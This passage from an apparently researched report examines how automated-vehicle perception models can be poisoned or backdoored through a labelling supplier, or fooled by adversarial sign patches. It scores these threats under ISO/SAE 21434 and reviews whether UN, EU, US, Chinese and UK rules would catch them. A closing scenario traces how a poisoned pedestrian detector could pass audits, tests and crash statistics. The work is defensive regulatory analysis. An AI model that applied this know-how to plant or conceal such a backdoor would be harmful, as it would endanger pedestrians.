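| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
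| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix assigns these ratings risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2, respectively. A severe impact with low feasibility therefore has the same risk value as a moderate impact with high feasibility, as *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also shows.

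The scores below are illustrative judgements, with three plausible versions of each threat:

| | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: employee, counting only the work | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Labels: employee, counting the wait for a release | 17 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Labels: outsider who must first get into the firm | 17 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 33 | Very low | 2 |
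| Patch: copy of a pattern known to fool this car | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High | 5 |
| Patch: new pattern, tried out on a rented car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Patch: pattern that requires the car's own weights | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 35 | Very low | 2 |

Both threats range from 2 to 5, depending on who attacks and what they already know. The employee's score rises by 13 points only because the time spent waiting for the poisoned model to reach the road counts as part of the attack. EVITA's scale gives 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months, which would return the attack to medium. The scores can also go out of date. Abdelkader, interviewed for a Fortune article on robotaxi security (2026), says AI has sharply cut the time attackers need to find and exploit weaknesses. Shortening six months to one would move the employee's attack from low to high.

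Breier and Hou found the same instability in attacks on car electronics, where one method of disturbing a chip could receive any of the four ratings. They recommend rating an attack as if the attacker were copying a known method, and assuming a component has no resistance until there is evidence of it. They wrote these rules for hardware, but the reasoning also applies to perception models. Following it would put both threats at 5 until the developer has evidence for a lower rating.

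An average from other cars isn't enough to rate the patch. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the test on four production models, estimates that its set-up represents at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Most of the tested attacks failed, but one worked every time on one system, even though its original paper reported a transfer rate below 20%. A low published rate therefore doesn't justify a low rating for an untested car.

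### What the other scoring methods leave out

The standard's two simpler methods can settle the patch's rating before anyone looks at the car. One depends only on how the attacker reaches the target, and rates network access high and physical access very low. The other uses the formula

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U,$$

where $V$ stands for the access route, $C$ for the attack's complexity, $P$ for the privileges the attacker needs and $U$ for whether a user has to do something. Physical access sets $V$ to 0.20. The other three factors are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so $E$ can't exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low.

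If a team classes a patch as a physical attack, its risk is 2, even if the pattern fools the car on every approach. The team could equally argue that the attack isn't physical, because nobody has to touch the car. Pavlitska and colleagues instead rate the feasibility of a sticker attack as medium, because the attacker has to be nearby, and that of poisoning training images as high. They arrive at a high risk for both.

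Measuring the attacker's effort doesn't remove the need for judgement. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) poisoned half the training data of a road-sign classifier on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes, including training. The attack would score zero for elapsed time if only running time counted, but hardly any supplier controls half of a developer's data. Schröder and Breier conclude that steps, time and computing resources can't be combined into a single value for effort.

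The standard's risk value also takes no account of whether the defender would notice the attack. ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, propose adding this:

$$R_{\text{det}} = 1 + I \cdot F \cdot E.$$

$I$ and $F$ are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and $E$ here is the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. Five of the rated attacks had the standard's maximum risk of 5, but their adjusted values ranged from 1.00 to 4.91.

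The same adjustment applies to the labelling supplier if $E$ is the chance that an audit finds no poisoned images. Checking 14% of Han and colleagues' dataset at random would leave a 5% chance of missing all 20 poisoned images. A risk of 5 corresponds to $I \cdot F = 4$, so the adjusted risk would fall to $1 + 4 \times 0.05 = 1.2$. If the poisoned labels look correct, $E$ stays at 1 and the risk stays at 5.

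The score leaves out some deterrents. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that conspicuous, costly or awkward attacks pose less danger in daily life than their success rates suggest. For example, a patch that covers half a sign may work perfectly but be removed within hours.

### Choosing a treatment

The standard allows a developer to avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Reducing it is the obvious choice when the risk comes from the labelling supplier. The developer can have a different firm label the images that the supplier films, sample each supplier's work separately, inspect images at the size the network receives, and scan the trained model for backdoors. A contract that makes the supplier liable would share the financial risk but wouldn't prevent a collision.

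To reduce the risk from the patch, the developer can test published patterns on its own car and retrain the model if any work. This makes published attacks harder to copy, but the risk from an attacker who devises a new pattern remains, rated 4 in the table. An up-to-date map of stop signs would help more, because the car could then stop for a sign it fails to detect. The developer might retain the remaining risk, such as that from temporary signs at roadworks, and reopen the decision when someone publishes a new attack.

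A developer that shares a risk, or retains it based on assumptions, records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim" and can monitor whether they still hold. These claims can support the cybersecurity case, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes as the argument for an item's cybersecurity. The safety case is a separate document, and each can depend on something the other doesn't establish. For example, a developer might assume in the safety case that the training data is sound, while the cybersecurity case covers only the car's computers.

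### What developers have published

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) bases Waymo's safety case on the "absence of unreasonable risk" and sets out criteria for hazards in the car's behaviour. Waymo's safety report (2020) lists vehicle cybersecurity as part of the company's system safety programme. A reposted Waymo job advertisement, *Senior Security Engineer*, includes threat analyses that comply with ISO/SAE 21434. These documents describe the methods Waymo says it uses, but they don't show how often an altered sign fools its cars.

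Nvidia, which supplies computers and driving software to carmakers, gives more detail on security. According to the NVIDIA safety report, the testing company TÜV SÜD has certified Nvidia's ISO/SAE 21434 process. Nvidia also describes threat models for the whole driving system, penetration tests, and security requirements for suppliers that extend "from raw data to processed input to control actions". A process certificate confirms that a company's way of working is suitable, but it doesn't measure how often any attack succeeds.

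Nvidia's account of how it selects and labels images is more directly relevant to poisoning. Teams in many regions label the images, which makes it harder for one dishonest person to control a large share of the labels. Early versions of a model help select which images to label next, which could make staged images with an unusual trigger more likely to be chosen.

Nvidia builds in redundancy by running more than 20 neural networks and combining cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. Using different networks protects against poisoned labels only if they aren't all trained on the same labels. Tesla's Full Self-Driving uses only cameras, so it has less redundancy.

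Nvidia also explains how it collects evidence for a safety case. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give example targets, such as no more than one camera error relevant to a lane change in 10,000 hours. They warn that a systematic fault in automatically generated lane labels can distort the final safety claim. A deliberate fault could do the same, since a test that used the attacker's labels would count the wrong lane as correct.

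The code for Baidu's Apollo is public, so researchers could look up how many missed frames its tracker tolerates and run the ControlLoc attack against it. The researchers, rather than Baidu, measured the resulting collision rates, but anyone can repeat the tests. Outsiders don't have that opportunity when a company publishes only its procedures.

### Reporting a weakness to the maker

Waymo takes part in the programme through which Google and its parent company, Alphabet, pay for reports of security flaws, but the programme excludes research on Waymo's vehicles and driving technology. Riders who tamper with a car's security controls may lose their accounts or face legal action. There are good reasons to discourage experiments on public roads, but the exclusion removes a financial incentive to look for the perception weaknesses this report covers.

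Nvidia has a response team that investigates reported vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs with its partners. Some manufacturers also help with the research, as one did when Hallyburton and Pajic installed their dormant malware in a lidar.

Public answers from developers can be hard to get. Waymo did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment after a prankster had 50 of its cars ordered to the same street in San Francisco. The prank exploited the booking service rather than the cars' perception, so the lack of response is weak evidence of how Waymo would treat a report about an adversarial patch.

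Wang and colleagues chose not to reveal which four brands they tested. If they had named the vulnerable model, attackers would have known where to try the two patterns that worked. But without the name, the model's owners can't find out that their car is affected, and nobody outside the company can check whether it has fixed the flaw.

### What crash statistics can and can't show

Developers can also cite their safety records on the road. The Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, and much stronger than Cruise's claim, described in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), to be safer than a human driver after one million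 driverless miles. Cruise later had a series of accidents, recalled its cars and stopped operating.

Even the better figure is nearly blind to attacks. Set the human rate of injury crashes at 1, so that Waymo's is 0.18 in ordinary driving. If a share $a$ of all miles involved an attack that made the car $k$ times as dangerous as a human driver, the overall rate would be

$$R = 0.18\,(1-a) + a\,k.$$

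Suppose an attack made the car 1,000 times as dangerous as a human driver and affected one mile in 100,000, or 2,700 of the 270 million. The overall rate would rise from 0.18 to 0.19, and the reported reduction in crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. If nobody attacked the cars, the crash record can't show how dangerous an attack would be.

The miles driven provide some evidence against backdoors with common triggers. If an event happens once every $T$ miles on average, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ miles is $e^{-n/T}$, which falls to 5% when $n = T \ln 20$, or about $3T$. A trigger that never appeared in 270 million miles therefore probably appears less than once every 90 million miles. If ordinary luggage made these cars overlook people, the problem would almost certainly have shown up by now. These miles would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a shirt that only the attacker owns,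 and a new version of the model could contain a backdoor that older versions lacked.

Topan and colleagues apply the same rule of thumb and ask for about 60,000 hours without an error to support a target of one failure per 20,000 hours. They add that the data must match the driving customers will do. An attacker deliberately creates conditions that differ from that driving, so more hours of normal traffic can't show how often the system would fail under attack.

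An average can also hide who bears the risk. Topan and colleagues cite safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. They call this "risk transfer" and require developers to rule it out. A backdoor that stops the car from detecting people in one kind of shirt would be an extreme case, and the fleet's average could stay excellent until someone wearing that shirt crossed a car's path.

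## What vehicle regulators require

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a carmaker can't sell a new model until a government authority has approved it. This type approval covers the design rather than each car, and countries that apply a rule under the UN's 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations recognise one another's approvals under that rule. The authority sees the company's evidence before the car reaches the road, so it could in principle notice that a perception model fails to detect people wearing a certain shirt. The United States doesn't require this approval and acts mostly after sale.

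### A certificate for the company, an approval for the car

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for itself and an approval for each type of vehicle.

The certificate covers the company's cybersecurity management system, meaning the procedures it uses to find, rate, treat and test risks, from development until the last car of a type leaves the road. The authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate valid for at most three years, which it can withdraw. The company must monitor for attacks on cars it has already sold and report the results at least once a year. It must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers.

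For the vehicle approval, the manufacturer carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protects the vehicle against the risks it finds and tests the protection. The authority checks the documents, then tests a sample of the documented measures on a vehicle to verify that they are in place. It concentrates on risks that the assessment rated as high. One common scoring method allows a manufacturer to rate a patch on a stop sign as a very low risk, in which case the authority will probably test other measures instead.

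### What Annex 5 lists

The risk assessment has to cover at least the threats in Annex 5, which also lists mitigations for them. Most of the entries concern ordinary computing, such as servers, wireless links, software updates, USB ports and encryption keys. The annex doesn't name training data, machine learning or adversarial inputs. The closest entries are these:

| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Mitigation listed there |
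|---|---|---|
| False labels from a supplier | 27.1: hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in software and hardware development |
| Backdoored model sent out in a genuine update | 12.3: software manipulated before the update process | Secure update procedures |
| Laser, sound or heat aimed at a sensor | 16.3: interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
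| Tampering with a sensor on the car | 32.1: manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Measures against unauthorised access |
| Patch on a road sign | None | None |

The sensor entries match these attacks poorly. The example in 32.1 is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox, and 16.3 is listed under a heading about remote keys and wireless connections. Controlling access to a camera's software does not stop a laser pointed at its lens. The annex's suggested mitigation for falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed, is closer to the defences that researchers have tested. It involves comparing data from different sources, much as a car can compare its camera with its lidar.

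General clauses partly fill the gap. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk" and manage risks from suppliers. If a listed mitigation isn't enough, they must find one that is. An authority that considers poisoned labels a relevant risk could therefore refuse to approve a car whose maker had ignored them.

The manufacturer could dispute this for an adversarial patch, because Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign does not touch any component of the car. That argument is weaker for a poisoned model, which runs on the car's own computer.

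Recent amendments to Regulation 155 don't seem to settle the question. The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved them in September 2026. They concern the regulation's scope, software identification and the authorities that issue certificates, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

### When the new UN rules take effect

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two rules for automated driving that share a technical basis, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while a global technical regulation is a template that each country may turn into its own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The United States, China and Canada take part in the global technical regulation system.

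Regulation 185 was not in force anywhere in early December 2026 and is expected to enter into force at the end of January 2027. In a formal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day. UN News had predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the new rules would enter into force in "roughly one month", which was wrong for Regulation 185.

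GTR 26 has existed since the vote on 24 June, but no carmaker has to follow it until a government adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vote formally establishes such a rule, and each country is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so has to explain why in writing.

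### Safety management, safety case, tests and monitoring

Both rules cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that may hand control back to a driver and those in cars with no driver. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, which an authority audits. It resembles the one in Regulation 155 but covers safety in general. The manufacturer then submits a safety case with evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, and must show that its simulator is credible. The authority reviews the case and audits whether the chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer monitors it and reports significant safety events. A recorder in the car stores safety-related data, which is protected against manipulation.

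The requirements for perception are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one from the draft of GTR 26, under which the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance". The draft sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. A car that misses a pedestrian because of a patterned shirt has failed that requirement, but the draft doesn't specify how many such patterns to test.

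Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that wrote the rules, said the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In September 2026, the UK submitted a paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, that lists requirements in Regulation 185 without a matching assessment provision, so there may be no defined way to check them.

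### AI and manipulation in the new rules

The new rules make cybersecurity a general duty and leave most of the details to Regulation 155, where a country applies it. The accompanying guidance document covers, among other questions, which security problems a manufacturer must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit (one of the car's small computers) and would delete "ADS control channel manipulated" from the examples. Under that wording, manufacturers would probably have to report malware in a lidar. A printed patch doesn't threaten a control unit, so a manufacturer might report it only if it led to a safety event.

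The guidance can't fill such gaps on its own, because the May 2026 draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains how to meet the requirements but adds no obligations. The UN forum had a newer version on its agenda in November and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The UN's work on AI in cars is at an earlier stage. A draft resolution from 2023 recommended that developers validate AI systems before putting them into vehicles. A more recent working paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate again and deliver as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. This means cars shouldn't learn directly from what they encounter on the road, so an attacker can't poison a model by driving past the car. But repeating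 the validation would not reveal a backdoor that the first validation missed.

In October 2026, Japan and the Netherlands each made a proposal to address what they think is missing from the rules. Japan wants to identify the problems that end-to-end systems pose for regulators, including how hard it is to find the cause of an accident, and then consider specific requirements. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover model development, monitoring and the whole life of the data, starting with its collection. Of these UN papers, the Dutch proposal comes closest to regulating training data. Both are still proposals, and the working group's deadline for the final drafts of its next amendments is January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

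### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles that drive within a set area, between fixed points or in car parks. Its one-sentence cybersecurity clause requires protection from unauthorised access in accordance with Regulation 155, but an attacker can put an adversarial patch on a road sign without accessing the vehicle.

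The safety clauses cover more, because they depend less on what caused an error. The regulation's definition of operational safety includes hazards from missed or false detections that occur without any part of the system failing. Unlike the draft of GTR 26, the regulation also sets numerical requirements. On urban and rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian at first, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

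For people and vehicles that suddenly enter the car's lane, the regulation specifies how much warning the car needs before it must be able to avoid a collision. If $v$ is the car's speed relative to them, the minimum time to collision is

$$T = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The deceleration $\beta$ is usually 6 m/s², $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds the car has to start braking, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, this gives $1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64$ seconds, which is about 27 metres of road. The rule applies if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A camera taking 20 frames per second records 14 frames in that time, enough for a tracker to keep following the person despite a few missed detections. If the detector misses the person in all 14 frames, the car won't brake in time.

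The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), extended safety management duties to every organisation involved in developing the driving system, including contracted suppliers. Manufacturers now need arrangements with these organisations, which seem to include data-labelling firms, through means such as contracts or a quality management system.

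The amendment also made unlimited sales of cars that park themselves possible. Other fully automated types remain limited to 1,500 registrations a year. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for parking tests and can demand extra scenarios. Many of the tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies that object, so these tests use something the system is already known to detect.

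The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more explicit about these attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. But the Act exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval laws from nearly all of its provisions, including this one. Its requirements for high-risk systems can still affect these vehicles indirectly, because Article 109 requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes detailed rules under the EU's General Safety Regulation.

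Regulation 2022/1426 is one of those detailed rules, so the Commission could add a clause on poisoned data to it. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment give progress in parking technology and alignment with UN definitions as reasons for the change, and they don't mention the AI Act. For now, the AI Act's article on poisoning and adversarial examples doesn't apply directly to an approved car.

### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

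In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve designs before sale, but it can investigate a suspected defect afterwards and order a recall. Its investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare could lead to one. As of May 2026, no federal safety standard for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. States can set their own conditions for driverless cars on their roads.

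A vulnerability to attack can lead to a recall even if nobody has been hurt, but only after someone finds it. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. If a carmaker's system failed to detect anyone wearing a shirt with a published adversarial pattern, the carmaker would have trouble arguing that this was not a defect.

Federal policy currently favours fewer requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove text it considers obsolete. Developers must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and NHTSA has applied to extend a lighter version of this requirement for three years. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027. The 15 proposed chapters include safety cases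 and testing methods, but none is about cybersecurity. NHTSA's separate cybersecurity guidance from 2022, which is also voluntary, is more specific than Regulation 155 because it lists altered road signs and blinded cameras among the risks to consider.

China approves vehicles before sale. Its mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026. It requires a management system like that of Regulation 155 and prescribes tests of external connections, communications, software updates and data protection. China also plans mandatory safety standards for Level 3 cars, which can ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their operating area. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the draft of GTR 26, with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs'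 *ADS* (2026). More detailed provisions could include prescribed tests, but the meeting report doesn't specify whether any involve manipulated inputs.

The United Kingdom is a party to the 1958 Agreement and has its own Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle needs authorisation as self-driving, and a company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The safety standard is again that of a careful and competent human driver. The Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information from the regulator and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

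### One poisoned detector on its way to approval

Suppose a European carmaker buys labelled street scenes for a robotaxi from an outside firm. An employee of that firm leaves out the bounding boxes around everyone wearing a particular T-shirt, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. The detector trained on those scenes misses people wearing that T-shirt but works normally for everybody else.

The audit under Regulation 155 is the first opportunity to catch the problem, because the auditor has to check how the company manages supplier risks. However, an auditor who asks only about suppliers of electronics and software may never hear of the labelling firm. If the company has a second firm label a random sample of the same images, it may find the missing boxes before it trains the model. The cybersecurity tests on the car itself won't detect the problem, because the model file is genuine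 and nobody has broken into anything.

Next, the authority examines the driving. It can run its own pedestrian tests, for which Regulation 2022/1426 suggests scenarios from Euro NCAP, a consumer crash-testing programme. A dummy in ordinary clothes crosses the road and the robotaxi stops. If the trigger were one of 10,000 shirt designs on sale, an authority that tried 20 of them would have a 0.2% chance of including it. The car passes the test even though it violates the requirement to avoid pedestrians, which makes no exception for clothing.

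The authority also checks the manufacturer's safety argument. If the manufacturer measured its detection rate on images labelled by the same firm that labelled the training data, every missed wearer counts as a correct result. An assessor could spot this weakness by asking who labelled the test data, without knowing about the shirt. The assessor could also ask for a backdoor scan of the trained model. Regulation 155 obliges manufacturers and suppliers to provide enough information for its checks even when it is commercially sensitive, so they cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality alone. However, none of these rules mentions such a scan.

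After launch, the authority relies on reports. A footnote in Regulation 2022/1426 suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an acceptable rate. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 3,000 hours a year, they would cover 4.5 million hours. At the suggested rate, that would mean 0.45 deaths a year, or about one every two years, so a single death caused by the backdoor would hardly stand out.

Investigators of that death would also have less evidence than the NTSB had in Tempe. The regulation requires the car to record events such as a collision, emergency braking or a system failure, with the time, place and software version. It doesn't list camera images or the detector's output. The record could show that the car never began to brake, but investigators would need the manufacturer's logs to learn that the car never detected the person.

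The other regimes offer different opportunities:

| | Where an authority could catch the backdoor | How it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 185, once in force | Audit of safety management; review of the evidence in the safety case | The evidence uses the same false labels, or the assessor doesn't ask about them |
| United States | Crash reports, a complaint or published research, followed by a recall | No approval before sale; one crash may look like an ordinary error |
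| China | Approval before sale; the planned standards for Level 3 and Level 4 | The cybersecurity tests concentrate on connections, updates and stored data |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation; inspectors after an incident | The tests don't include the trigger |

The UK has suggested ways to approve a driving system separately from the car it goes into, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. An independent audit of the supplier could be more thorough, and carmakers wouldn't each have to repeat it. But in the same paper, the UK warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The paper trail could also become harder to follow, because the carmaker in the example would be one step further from the firm that drew the boxes.

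### Should regulators prescribe adversarial tests?

The case for rules about process is strongest for backdoors, because an authority can't test for a trigger it doesn't know. It can still check who handled the data, whether a second firm checked the labels and whether anyone scanned the model. Such requirements also stay useful longer than a list of attacks. The stickers that fooled a classifier in 2017 are very different from attacks that use heat lamps or a flashing light, and the next amendments to Regulation 185 may not be ready until 2029.

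Carmakers can also train for a fixed test. If every authority used the same ten patches, a manufacturer could add those ten to its training data and pass, even if an eleventh still worked. Adversarial patches often transfer poorly between models, so a standard set might miss a car's real weakness even if the manufacturer hadn't trained for the test. Under the Dutch proposal for an AI management system, authorities would need no AI tests for individual products and wouldn't have to approve each model update again, which the proposal presents as an advantage. The drawback is that if an update introduced a backdoor, only the company's own checks could catch it.

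Supporters of prescribed tests can cite the production car that two published sign attacks fooled in every run. Testing the car against published patterns would have exposed the problem quickly, whereas a company with a well-documented process can miss it if it never considered patches. Results from a common test could also be compared between brands, unlike safety cases that each manufacturer writes for itself.

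It is hard to decide what a pass would mean. An authority could feasibly do the 299 runs needed to support a 1% limit for a few patterns in simulation, but not on a track. A smaller test could still find gross weaknesses, but a pass would not prove resistance.

Regulators could rely mainly on audits of data and suppliers for backdoors, and use tests for patches and sensor attacks, where a tester can see the cause. To stop manufacturers from training for the test, regulators could choose the patterns themselves, keep them secret and change them every year. They could also have new patterns computed against the car's own model, which is a harder test than any published patch.

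Some of this may be possible without new legislation. Regulation 2022/1426 allows an authority to check any of its performance requirements with its own tests, and one of those requirements is to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. The requirement doesn't specify the test dummy's clothing, so an authority may be able to use a dummy wearing an adversarial pattern.
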